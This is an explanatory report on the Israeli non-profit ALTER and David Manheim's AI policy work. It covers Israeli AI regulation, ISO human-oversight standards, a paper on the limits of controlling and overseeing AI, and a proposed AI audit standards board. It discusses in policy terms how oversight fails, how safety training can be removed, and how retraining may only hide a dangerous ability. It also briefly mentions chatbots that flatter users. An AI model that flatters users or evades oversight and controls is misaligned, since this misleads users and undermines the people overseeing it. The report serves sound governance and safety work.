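# David Manheim and ALTER: AI policy work in Israel and internationally

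## ALTER and its work with the Israeli government

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small Israeli non-profit that does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems beyond human control. David Manheim, a policy researcher, started setting it up in 2021 and directs it. In AI, ALTER is mainly concerned with how governments, standards bodies and companies test, audit and oversee AI systems, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It first tried to influence the Israeli government, but by the end of 2024 nearly all of its policy work had moved to international bodies.

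Most public information about this work comes from ALTER itself, which posts an update twice a year on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and effort. The updates are frank about setbacks and help establish dates. But their readers include ALTER's funders, and outside documents confirm only a few of the updates' claims.

### Founding and funding

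In its June 2022 launch post, ALTER said it wanted to "build up an academic and policy focus in Israel" on preventing catastrophes. It began with the academic side, holding an AI safety conference later that year with a joint centre of the Technion and the University of Haifa, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke. The Technion's web page for the *AI Safety Israel Conference* (2022) lists Manheim as an organiser and as ALTER's director.

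ALTER's first funding came from two effective altruism funds. Then the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave it enough to cover most of its operations for 18 months. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, ALTER had spent or committed about a third of the grant. It put the remaining money in a separate account. In early 2023 ALTER reported that, because of the FTX grant, its bank had stopped it from receiving money from any international organisation. A year later it announced a settlement with the FTX estate under which it returned all the unspent money.

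The EA Forum entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, which Manheim last edited in May 2024, lists grants to ALTER totaling about $1.2 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave $423,000, and Effective Altruism Funds gave more than $150,000. The Future Fund gave $320,000, most of which was returned. Lightspeed Grants gave $316,900 for mathematical research on AI alignment, not for policy work.

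Restrictions on grants also limited what ALTER could do in a parliament. ALTER (2025) wrote that lobbying "cannot be funded via nonprofit grants". Six months earlier, it had said only that grant restrictions made such work difficult to pay for. Contract income did not have this limit. In 2024 Manheim began consulting on biological risk for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and ALTER became a subcontractor on a mathematical project for ARIA, a British government research agency. ALTER used some of the proceeds to pay a political lobbyist to work on a bill to add iodine to table salt. It has not reported paying anyone to lobby on AI.

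The mix of funding has changed since then. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy and two grantors from the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave ALTER money that it could spend only on AI policy. By mid-2026 ALTER tentatively expected to have its basic costs covered until the end of 2028, but the RAND contract, one of its two main sources of unrestricted income, had ended.

### Israel's AI policy

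Israel's AI policy relies heavily on soft law, which is the guidance, principles and voluntary standards that a government promotes without giving them legal force. Regulation, by contrast, means binding rules that a public authority can enforce. A standard is an agreed document that sets out how to do something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The policy goes back to a government resolution of August 2021, which made the minister of innovation, science and technology responsible for AI, including its regulation and ethics. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then the minister, released the first draft for public comment in October 2022, according to Goldschmidt (2024) in *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence*, a review for the Knesset, Israel's parliament. *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the ministry's official English summary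 of the final version, dates the draft to 17 November 2022. The final version came out in December 2023. Goldschmidt says most of it was already in the draft, which suggests that the public comments changed it only slightly.

The central decision was to have no general AI act for now. Instead, regulators in fields such as banking, health and transport each judge whether AI in their own field needs new rules. The ministry reasons that contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law already deal with part of the problem, and that a sector's own regulator knows best where the gaps are. When a regulator does act, the ministry wants it to match the rule to the risk of the particular use and to proceed in small steps, with pilot projects and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). It also wants regulators to prefer soft tools where possible, such as non-binding ethical principles,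 standards, voluntary recommendations and self-regulation. The ministry did not rule out a general law, and said the government should periodically reconsider whether one is needed.

The ministry also recommended ethical principles, adapted from those of the OECD, that cover human dignity and privacy, non-discrimination, transparency, safety, accountability and economic growth. The principles are not binding, and the ministry said they should not be used to interpret the law. To coordinate regulation across sectors, it proposed an AI Policy Coordination Center, a body of civil servants that would advise regulators, keep their efforts consistent and represent Israel in international forums. The center's listed functions do not include enforcement.

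Finance is one example of how this works in practice. An interim report on AI in the financial sector was open for comment until 15 December 2024. One of its proposals, as the law firm Meitar explained to clients in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024), would let financial firms use data from credit information databases. The Bank of Israel opposed it. A sectoral approach can easily handle a dispute like this, which concerned data access in one industry and involved officials who know that industry well.

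Frontier AI fits a sectoral approach much less well, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. The dangers that worry ALTER, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, can also arise before any bank or hospital buys it. The ministry emphasized the use and deployment of AI, and named seven challenges: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, disclosure that one is dealing with a machine, safety, accountability and privacy. Under safety, it discussed technical faults and deliberate tampering, and said developers generally have an incentive to deal with these themselves. The English summary contains nothing on mass-casualty misuse or losing control of a system, and frontier AI comes up only once, as a subject for future work.

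The ministry warned that harmful decisions could go unnoticed without human oversight. But it also doubted that requiring a human in the process is always possible or even desirable, since automation is often the system's purpose. That left open when the law should require a human and what that person should be responsible for. Manheim later worked on much the same problem in international standards.

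Criticism of the government in the Knesset focused instead on how limited its AI plans were. Goldschmidt noted that Israel had set relatively few concrete tasks and that much of its strategy consisted of declarations. Goldschmidt also cited a 2023 ranking of countries that placed Israel seventh overall in AI but 47th for government strategy, but could not tell whether the low mark reflected the strategy's content or only the fact that it was still unpublished. The state had approved about one billion shekels for AI over two phases of its national programme, with no third phase agreed. Some critics argued that such a limited programme would prevent Israel from gaining the standing in AI that it has in cybersecurity.

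In November 2024 the state comptroller, who audits the government, published a special report on national preparedness, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A Knesset committee discussed it on 9 December. The chair, Mickey Levy, concluded from the report that no single body was in charge of a national AI programme, and complained that the programme still lacked approval six years after a government decision to advance the field, according to the minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 164 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2024). Five weeks later the Knesset's AI subcommittee met on an urgent motion titled "Israel is deteriorating in AI compared with the rest of the world", according to its minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025).

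These complaints are about speed, money and leadership. They give a government good reason to spend more and coordinate better, but little reason to write binding safety rules for the most advanced models.

The later steps look consistent with this. The ministry official Yosef Gedalyahu attended the December 2024 session as a senior manager for AI regulation and policy. By February 2025 his title was head of a centre for AI regulation and policy, according to the attendance list in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 58 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025). The centre is apparently the coordinating body that the ministry had recommended in 2023. In April 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds technology development, published its *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has an early chapter on the "AI Investment Race". For the programme's second phase,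 the authority announced a national AI research institute, more AI in public services, and a research centre to advise ministries and local authorities on AI policy.

Parliament, meanwhile, had passed no AI law. *Artificial Intelligence Law in Israel* (Azaria, Brook and colleagues, 2025) reports that two bills were under consideration as of September 2025. One would amend the penal code to deal with deepfakes.

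### ALTER's contacts with the ministries and the Knesset

The only public record of ALTER's part in making this policy is half a sentence in an update it posted in early 2023. Listing its plans, ALTER said it was engaging with the Israeli government "internally on AI regulatory policy". The rest of the sentence is about the foreign ministry and pandemics, so "internally" probably means domestic policy rather than diplomacy. ALTER did not say which ministry it was talking to or what it was asking for.

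The timing was good, because the draft had just come out and the final text was most of a year away. The ministry has said that it consulted civil society organisations and academics at length. ALTER could have been one of them, but the English summary does not name them. No written comment by ALTER on this draft, or on any later Israeli AI draft, has turned up in Hebrew or English. ALTER may have given its advice in conversation or in an unpublished paper, but the content is unknown and so cannot be compared with the final policy.

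ALTER did not claim any influence on Israel's AI policy in its next two updates. In mid-2023 it reported in detail that it had run the conference, supported the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's alignment research, pressed for Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, launched the salt project and studied how Israeli laboratories use genetic sequencing. On AI governance it reported that Manheim had done "a number of small projects", largely with other groups, and it did not mention the Israeli draft. In the following update, published shortly after the ministry had adopted its policy, ALTER listed papers and debates on safety culture, pausing AI development and audit standards, all for an international readership. It did not mention the new policy. ALTER told its funders about reading groups and co-working days, so it would presumably have told them if it had helped to shape a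 national AI policy. Its silence is the best evidence that it did not, or not in any way that it could point to.

By mid-2024, ALTER was describing its AI policy work as "in the international domain". At the end of the year, it again reported contact with the Israeli government. It said it had attended a number of meetings of the Knesset's Science and Technology Committee on AI progress and regulation, and had met "some of the key actors in Israel". It did not claim to have testified or submitted anything.

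ALTER's attendance at Knesset meetings on AI progress and regulation rests on its own word, which there is no particular reason to doubt. The Knesset publishes minutes with attendance lists, and neither Manheim nor ALTER is listed for the December 2024 session on the comptroller's report or for the AI subcommittee's session of 15 May 2024, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3 מישיבת ועדת המשנה בנושא בינה מלאכותית וטכנולוגיות מתקדמות* (2024). Their absence from these lists is little evidence against ALTER's account, because the December session belonged to a different committee and the May session was about jobs. The Knesset also notes that the lists come from a computerised record of invitees and may contain errors and omissions.

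The May list is more useful for showing who gets a hearing. Officials from the labour, education, defence and innovation ministries attended, as did staff of the Bank of Israel. Microsoft's Israeli branch sent its chief legal adviser and its head of government relations, and its chief scientist joined by video. The head of the insurance company Lemonade was there, along with a partner from Goldman Sachs, a trade union official, several academics and a researcher from the Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute. Farkash-Hacohen, who had published the 2022 draft as minister, chaired the meeting and recalled that the subcommittee had already held sessions on ethics and regulation, on deepfakes and on technological independence. A non-profit with one senior policy person could attend such a meeting, but changing the agenda would have been harder.

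ALTER seems to have reached the same view. In the update that reported the Knesset meetings, it judged Israeli regulation "unlikely to be directly impactful" and said it would keep watching and engage if an opportunity came up. It gave no reasons, but Israel's policy suggests some. Israel had decided against a general AI act, so there was no bill to improve. Sectoral regulators deal with firms that use AI, while the companies that train frontier models are mostly American and Chinese. The ministry had also committed Israel to staying as consistent as possible with leading countries and international organisations, so someone who wants to change Israeli rules may do better to change foreign ones first. ALTER has not made this last argument in its updates, but its choices are consistent with it.

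ALTER's remark that its policy focus was "almost exclusively international" comes from its account of a failed application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where one grantor had objected that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER therefore had a motive to play down its Israeli work, but the rest of the update supports the remark. Its AI policy section has three paragraphs on American, European and international bodies, followed by one on the Knesset. ALTER's work in Israel was mainly training and encouraging researchers, to which it added an annual prize for AI safety research in late 2025.

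### AI-enabled biological risk

In 2025, ALTER returned to Israeli regulation to work on biological risks from AI. The concern is that AI systems could help people design or produce a dangerous pathogen, including people who lack the training to do it unaided. Manheim was better placed to work on this than on AI policy in general, because he had worked on biological risk for years and had written a RAND report on how AI might be used to design pathogens. He presented the report at a side event of the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 December 2025. ALTER also had a specific body to approach, Israel's national board overseeing "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could be used to cause harm as well as to prevent it.

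In mid-2025 ALTER reported initial discussions with Israeli biosafety specialists about how to monitor and regulate synthetic biology and AI-enabled bioengineering, and hoped to advise on adapting the regulations. By December it was starting to work with the national board on possible changes to the rules, with advice from partners abroad, and Manheim was due to speak at a national biorisk conference on December 30. In its next update, ALTER described a talk by Manheim at the annual seminar of the health ministry's council on research into biological disease agents, probably the same event. He spoke about when malicious use of AI should cause concern and how to counter it.

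According to ALTER, the talk led to useful conversations about updating Israel's biorisk laws, but by mid-2026 much of the work was on hold because of the war. ALTER has not said in its updates which rules it would change or how. At the end of 2023, war had also brought its work on infectious disease policy and the Biological Weapons Convention to what it called "a near-complete standstill", as almost all government attention was on the fighting.

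## Human oversight in international AI standards

International standards became ALTER's main route to influence after it decided that Israeli AI regulation was unlikely to matter much. Most of this work takes place in SC 42, the committee that writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Manheim's main project there is ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight of AI systems. The guide addresses what a person overseeing an automated system must be able to do for the oversight to prevent any harm, a question the Israeli ministry had left open.

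### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, and only these bodies vote on a standard. Experts like Manheim draft the text and comment on it.

The process begins with a proposal. If the committee accepts it, a working group writes a working draft. When the group thinks the text is ready, the whole committee studies it as a committee draft and comments on it, sometimes over more than one round. Once the committee agrees, all of ISO's members vote on a draft international standard, or DIS, which needs approval from 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). The members then vote to confirm a final draft, or FDIS, with the same threshold, and ISO publishes the standard. ISO can skip the final vote if the DIS ballot leads to no technical changes.

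Work on ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), has taken more than three years. It began on 21 August 2023, according to DIN's project entry. The working group was still preparing its draft in late 2024, according to a status list from BIS, India's standards body. The committee ballot opened on 20 December 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and the 12-week DIS ballot opened on 24 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Germany took public comments until 16 February 2026. Three years is a long time in AI, which is partly why Manheim has criticised static standards.

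ALTER says that Manheim has been a co-author of 42105 since 2024. The public catalogue entries list committees, not drafters, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the wording is Manheim's. During the DIS ballot, ALTER hoped for small wording changes to clarify what human oversight requires. Manheim then attended SC 42's meeting in Singapore in mid-April 2026, and by the middle of the year ALTER reported that the draft had reached the FDIS stage. That suggests the ballot had led to technical changes, but nothing public shows what they were or whether ALTER got the ones it wanted.

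The target publication date for 42105 was late 2026. ISO's list for July 2026 does not include it among the standards published that month or the final drafts sent out for a vote. It is unclear whether ISO has published it since.

ISO and its members sell their drafts, so only the scope statement of 42105 is free to read. According to that statement, 42105 is meant to provide "guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems" for organisations of every type and for the whole life of a system. It extends TS 8200, a 2024 specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable. TS 8200 covers how to observe a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, according to ISO/IEC (2024).

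Because 42105 is guidance, it contains recommendations rather than requirements, and an auditor could not normally certify a company against it. According to ALTER, the draft explains that human oversight is not a trivial requirement and that an organisation cannot meet it just by naming someone who is notionally "in the loop". ALTER's description is the only public account of this part of the draft.

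### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

No company has to follow 42105. ALTER has spent years on it because the law often calls for organisations to follow "best practice" without defining it, and a standard then sets the minimum.

In negligence law, for example, a court deciding whether a hospital was negligent asks what a reasonably careful hospital would have done. If an AI system recommends a fatal dose and the nurse whose job is to check it clicks "approve", the patient's family can cite a published standard on human oversight as evidence of what careful organisations do. The hospital then has to explain why it did less. The standard has a more direct effect when a contract or law requires the hospital to follow it.

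But a weak standard can protect a careless organisation in the same way. If anyone with an "approve" button counted as human oversight under the standard, the hospital could cite it in its own defence. Small changes of phrasing therefore matter, and the value of ALTER's work depends on the exact text, which few outsiders have read.

### The difference between control and oversight

Manheim explained the reasoning behind this work in a paper with Aidan Homewood of GovAI, a British research institute. ALTER said the two wrote it to address specific problems in the ISO discussions. They released it in July 2025, and Manheim presented it in January 2026 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

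In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that laws and company policies treat "oversight" and "control" as the same thing and assume that they work. They define control as steering a system before or during its operation, by technical means or through the people who run it, to prevent failures. Oversight means reviewing the system afterwards or governing it through policy, so that someone finds and corrects failures or has an incentive to avoid future ones. They use "supervision" to cover both.

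Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control. For example, a company may hire people to attack its own model before release, and they may find that it gives dangerous instructions. Their testing is oversight, but it protects nobody until someone changes the model or blocks the requests that produce those instructions.

Whether supervision counts as oversight or control sometimes depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When inspectors reject faulty products at the end of an automated factory line, their work is oversight if the system is the line alone, but control if the system includes the inspectors. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary, as long as it states the choice and explains how the supervision works. They count a chatbot's safety training as control because it shapes the output before a user sees it. A user who later removes that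 training has defeated a control that did exist.

The public scope of 42105 groups control and monitoring together as "human oversight", the usage the paper tries to replace. The paper did not change this wording, which was the same in the committee draft of December 2024, before the paper came out, and in the DIS of November 2025, after it. The body of the standard may still distinguish the two.

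To control a system, someone must either define in advance what it may do or judge its actions in real time. A fuel injector runs too fast for anyone to watch, but engineers can set its limits in advance because they know the whole system and every situation it will operate in. Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory, in which controlling a system depends on knowing it and getting enough feedback from it. When the setting changes or the system can take an open-ended range of actions, they consider it impossible to design controls that limit failures, at least until researchers can build reliable models of the world and prove claims about them.

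The usual substitute is a human in the loop, a person who must act before the automated process can continue. This can work if the designers build the system around that person's judgment, but often they only add someone to approve what the computer has already decided.

An overseer must understand the system well enough to notice when it fails. A second reviewer can catch what the first was too tired to notice, but not a kind of failure that neither understands. An overseer who watches the system live also needs enough time to intervene before the damage is done.

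Review after the event depends on someone being able to reverse or repair the failure at an acceptable cost, as a bank often can with a fraudulent transfer. If the harm is permanent, a review can still warn other firms and give managers a reason to be careful, but only if people hear about the accident. The authors therefore see a strong public-policy argument against letting firms keep accidents secret. They also think honest reporting depends on a firm's safety culture, meaning the shared habits that make people notice and report dangers, and perhaps on outside audits.

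An invented case shows how easily these conditions fail. A benefits office has an AI system that decides 300 claims an hour, and a clerk must approve each decision before it takes effect. This is meant to be what the paper calls control, but the clerk has only 12 seconds for each claim. If it takes three minutes to read a file properly, the clerk can check 20 claims an hour and has to approve the other 280 unread. Suppose the system gets 2% of claims wrong, or six an hour. A clerk who picks files at random and never misses a mistake in them will catch about one every two and a half hours.

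Telling the clerk to be more careful does not change this. The office could employ 15 clerks instead of one, or slow the system down. It could also stop claiming that a person controls every decision and instead rely on oversight, by sampling decisions afterwards, letting people appeal, and paying quickly when they are right. That may be good enough for a late payment, but it would not be for a drug pump.

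Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure, which multiplies the share of cases that the supervision covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of detected failures it fixes. The clerk covers one case in 15, so even with perfect detection and repair the result is below 7%. If half of the wrongly decided claims reached an appeals office that recognised 80% of the errors and fixed 90% of those, the result would be 36%.

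### When supervision is impossible or unnecessary

The paper's most important claim is that some systems cannot have meaningful supervision of either kind. One example is a language model that edits the code of a large program. Automated tests can catch some errors, but a person watching the changes will often not understand their effects, since even the program's own developers often do not. A further problem with frontier AI is that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone will ever be able to control such systems robustly. They add that reviews after the fact are not enough to prevent a loss of control, even when those reviews satisfy a company's formal duties.

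They also accept that some systems need little or no supervision, such as a text adventure game whose underlying models already have their own safeguards. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up most of the developer's control. They think this can be reasonable if the benefits clearly outweigh the foreseeable misuse, and they want the developer to make that argument openly. But they warn that it is easy to call a product harmless without having thought about it.

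They propose written evidence for everything else. A developer would record, for each method of supervision, when it acts, which risks it addresses, what the people involved do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The review matters because a change in how a system is used can make the method ineffective without anyone noticing. For example, a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain has no one to do so when the passengers are children.

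The authors then adapt a scale from Microsoft to rate how well a team supervises its AI systems:

| Level | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not define the risks or measure whether its methods address them, and publishes nothing about them |
| 2 | Publishes its methods, but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves out key ones |
| 3 | Publicly and correctly matches methods to risks, but has no full process that monitors all the important ones |
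| 4 | Publishes risks, trade-offs and safeguards with the model, but only for some stages of its life or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | Addresses all appropriate risks, including those that others have found in similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks |

Manheim and Homewood call any controls at level 1 "safety-washing" because such controls give false assurance. Level 5 is very demanding: a company would have to publish its safeguards for a model before any outsider had used it. The scale mostly rates what a team does and discloses, so a good score is weak evidence that the supervision works. Manheim and Homewood ask for a separate argument that the methods are sufficient for the risk. They did not try the scale on any real company, and two assessors might well disagree about what counts as an "appropriate" risk.

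When Manheim presented the paper online, the replies contained more agreement than objection. One reader agreed fully and hoped the standard for the EU's AI Act would be corrected. Another asked whether the main point was that meaningful oversight stops bad behaviour before it happens, whereas companies with well-known models wait for the public to complain. Manheim answered that this was only part of it, and that almost nobody, in almost any application of AI, has supervision that is sufficient by the paper's criteria, or at least nobody explains how it works. For frontier models, Manheim added, developers cannot even describe the possible failures clearly enough for a human watcher to recognise one. At best they have automated checks for a vague set of things the model should refuse. When users expose an egregious failure, such as a chatbot that flatters them, the developers mostly make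 another ad hoc adjustment.

This claim is stronger than the paper can support. Manheim and Homewood did not survey companies, and a bank or hospital may supervise a system carefully without publishing how. They do show that an outsider cannot tell real supervision from nominal supervision without documents, which is enough to justify asking for those documents.

### ISO standards and the EU AI Act

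In mid-2025 ALTER made a much larger claim for its work at ISO, saying that the EU explicitly expected ISO standards to define AI Act terms such as "human oversight". It cited a technical report by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. If ALTER was right, 42105 would help determine what the law requires of companies across the EU.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the people overseeing a system should understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override it or stop it safely. The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal,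 a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, independently of ISO, but they sometimes adopt an ISO text. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, for example, is a proposed European edition of ISO's 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI. ISO's standard on AI terminology also has a European edition, and in 2025 Slovenia's standards body held a public enquiry on an amendment to it about generative AI (SIST, 2025). ALTER is therefore right that some of Europe's AI vocabulary comes from ISO.

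For human oversight, however, CEN and CENELEC are writing their own text. In early 2026 VDE, a German technical association, described a coming European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that CEN and CENELEC planned to have harmonised under the Act. Human oversight has apparently since moved to a separate part, which BSI published as a British draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July 2026. BSI lists no international equivalent for this draft, whereas its *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is marked as identical to ISO/IEC 42105. The European text also goes further, since CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains requirements as well as guidance.

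ALTER's claim is therefore wrong about human oversight, or at least out of date. In their paper, Manheim and Homewood more accurately write that the Act leaves the definition to standards groups "like ISO and CEN/CENELEC".

The drafters of the European standard can still borrow from 42105, and CEN and CENELEC could adopt it later, as they are doing with ISO's management standard. It would have the legal effect of a harmonised standard only if the Commission also listed it. For now, 42105 is more likely to matter in contracts, in negligence cases and in countries without detailed rules of their own.

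### Generative AI risks and reliability tests

ALTER has also contributed to two technical specifications, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or its members do not yet agree enough for a full standard. ALTER's own updates are the only public source for this work.

ISO/IEC TS 25568 covers how to address the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. ALTER tried to have loss of control, bioterrorism and other global catastrophes explicitly included among the risks to consider. Companies often use such a list as a checklist, so a team that assesses a new model only for bias, privacy and false information may never ask whether it could help someone make a pathogen. If bioterrorism is on the list, the team has to write something about it, and an auditor or a court can later ask what it wrote. But a company can consider a risk in one paragraph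 and then do nothing about it. ALTER has not said whether the committee accepted its wording.

ALTER pressed for ISO/IEC TS 25570, which is about reliability, to be clear about what reliability tests cannot show. For example, a system with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. A clean run of that length therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which at a million uses a day still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

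Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure for a general-purpose model. Users find new tasks for it, and some of them try to make it fail. Testing it on ordinary questions gives little evidence of how it will perform in either case. Neither specification was among those that ISO published or sent for a final vote in July 2026. Manheim has meanwhile begun work in SC 42's joint working group on evaluation, which focuses mainly on the limits of testing.

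## Independent audits and evaluation of AI models

When a company claims to follow ISO's standards on AI, someone has to check whether it does. Manheim proposes an audit standards board, a permanent independent body that would write the rules for auditing AI and keep revising them. An audit here is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, that reports what is and is not true of it. It covers more than an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves.

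*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025), published in *AI & Society*, sets out the proposal and distinguishes standards for AI systems from standards for auditing them. A standard for AI might require a bank to keep the racial bias of its loan model below some level. An audit standard would specify how an auditor measures that bias, which records the bank must hand over and what goes into the report.

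### Why existing checks fall short

The paper criticizes each of the usual ways of checking AI companies. Transparency is the simplest. Developers commonly publish a "model card" describing a new model, but they write it themselves, and some have released the full card only long after the model. Disclosing a danger also doesn't reduce it unless somebody acts on the disclosure.

Internal auditors have better access to staff and systems, but they answer to the company they are checking. If nobody outside has a say in what they look for, their work easily becomes safety-washing. The authors compare this to a business that refuses an external audit of its accounts because it has already checked them. They accept that outside auditors may have to work inside the company and sign confidentiality agreements, but they want the agreements to be public so that readers know what the auditors could not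 say. A board could insist on this for everyone, which an auditor negotiating alone with a developer could hardly do.

Industry groups can write rules that companies will accept, but this lets the companies decide the rules. The authors welcome the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, as an attempt to ensure that standards exist, but object that it could leave the industry in control of them. They criticize Microsoft's "maturity model" for responsible AI more harshly, calling it a clear attempt to sidestep regulators. Manheim nevertheless adapted a Microsoft scale in his paper with Homewood a few months later.

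Regulation has legal force, but it changes slowly, and the authors distrust any fixed rule, whoever writes it. ChatGPT moved to new underlying models and began to handle images within a year, so the authors consider an audit standard written for the first version useless by the end of 2023. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, and no internal audit had tested for that. A model can also become more dangerous without changing if someone else releases a better biological design tool that it can operate.

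Another weakness of fixed tests is that developers may see them in advance. The authors cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. Such access can make a score meaningless even if the company never trains on the material. Fixed limits also tend to become targets. If a rule allows a bias of up to 5% and reducing it costs money, a company has a reason to stop at 4.9%.

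### What the board would do

The authors want auditors to examine how a company builds and runs a model as well as the model itself. They also call for a change in the industry's culture and for a body with the authority to keep revising the rules.

Auditors need to see the process because tests of the finished model can miss a great deal. Later tests may not detect tampering with the training data. A user who can train the model further may be able to remove its safety training, so auditors should also test it without that training. Abilities can appear suddenly during training, so audits may be needed before it ends. The authors also suggest that developers write down beforehand what they expect a new model to be able to do. If it does much more or much less, the auditor learns how well the developer understands it.

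Safety culture matters because staff who see audits as an obstacle will hide problems, or fix only the ones the auditor found. The authors would have auditors survey employees, inspect the company's risk register, and check that it has a clear procedure for stopping training. They take aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow, since a safety failure in those industries is also a business failure. The comparison shows a weakness in the plan, because an AI company can usually patch a bad model and carry on, whereas an airline cannot undo a crash. The authors concede that until developers themselves want safety, auditors will meet resistance or, at best, grudging compliance.

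The board would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about training, with more specific guidelines that it could change quickly. It would answer new questions as they arose, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) does for American accountants. The strictness of an audit would also depend on how the AI system is used. A system that designs dental implants would face a stricter audit than one that designs car parts, which in turn would face a stricter audit than one that makes objects for online games.

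The authors also insist that auditors must be able to record failures. Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen, and the company retrains it until it refuses. If the company controls the audit, the public may learn only that the model passed. Under the authors' rule, the auditor would report both the failure and the repair. The failure still matters because retraining may only have hidden the ability, which a clever prompt could bring back, and because other companies could learn from the case.

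The rule comes from accounting, where auditors report a serious misstatement even after the firm has corrected it, because a firm that misled them once may have done so elsewhere. By the same logic, a company that gives auditors a dangerous model and expects them to find the faults has already failed to build a safe one. A responsible company should have a record of failures it caught itself, and the authors would treat the lack of one as a warning sign. They contrast this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By their account, OpenAI responds to a high risk rating under the framework by adding safeguards until it can argue that the model is below the company's own threshold.

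The paper is less clear about what should happen after an auditor records a failure. One passage leaves all requirements to regulators and lawmakers. A financial auditor who finds that a firm is insolvent has still completed the audit. Another passage calls for standards groups to define tests that a model must pass, and for development or release to stop if it fails. Publishing findings requires access and a good reputation, but halting a release also requires legal power, and the paper does not explain where the board would get it.

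### Who would host, fund and obey a board

In the industries that Manheim and his co-authors take as models, a government usually supplies that power. The American aviation and drug regulators are government agencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is an organisation of states. FASB is closer to what the authors want because it is private, but American listed companies follow its rules because the securities regulator requires them to, and FASB sets rules for accounting, not auditing. The authors want their board to be separate from government so that it can adapt quickly. At first, it would therefore depend on companies agreeing to take part.

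ALTER argued in mid-2025 that frontier companies had good reason to agree, because they could point to one international standard instead of vague best practices and different rules in each country. It asked its readers who might host the board, and cautioned that a large group of stakeholders would have to support the idea first. The paper leaves the board's funding and structure to a coalition of companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies, which would also decide whether the board accredits auditors, oversees tests or only publishes standards. ALTER has not since reported that any company has agreed or that anyone has offered to host the board.

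Interest in outside audits has since grown. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Such laws could make a board's rules binding. In September 2026, after several frontier companies had called for embedding outside evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and take no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are similar to the paper's requirements for auditors, but the companies are free to ignore them.

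Independence is harder to secure than the letter suggests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's own standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman writes that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. An evaluator may also be lenient with a company for fear of losing future access.

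An audit standards board would face some of the same pressures. Companies that funded it voluntarily could threaten to stop, and private donors might own shares in those companies. A compulsory levy on all large developers would remove that threat, but only a government can impose one.

A new board could also add to the confusion it is meant to end. In the preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) called the creation of auditing standards itself "actively harmful", because it multiplies inconsistent standards that nobody heeds. They softened this in the abstract of the published paper, saying only that current approaches "can be" harmful, but in the introductions of both versions they call the current way of developing AI standards harmful.

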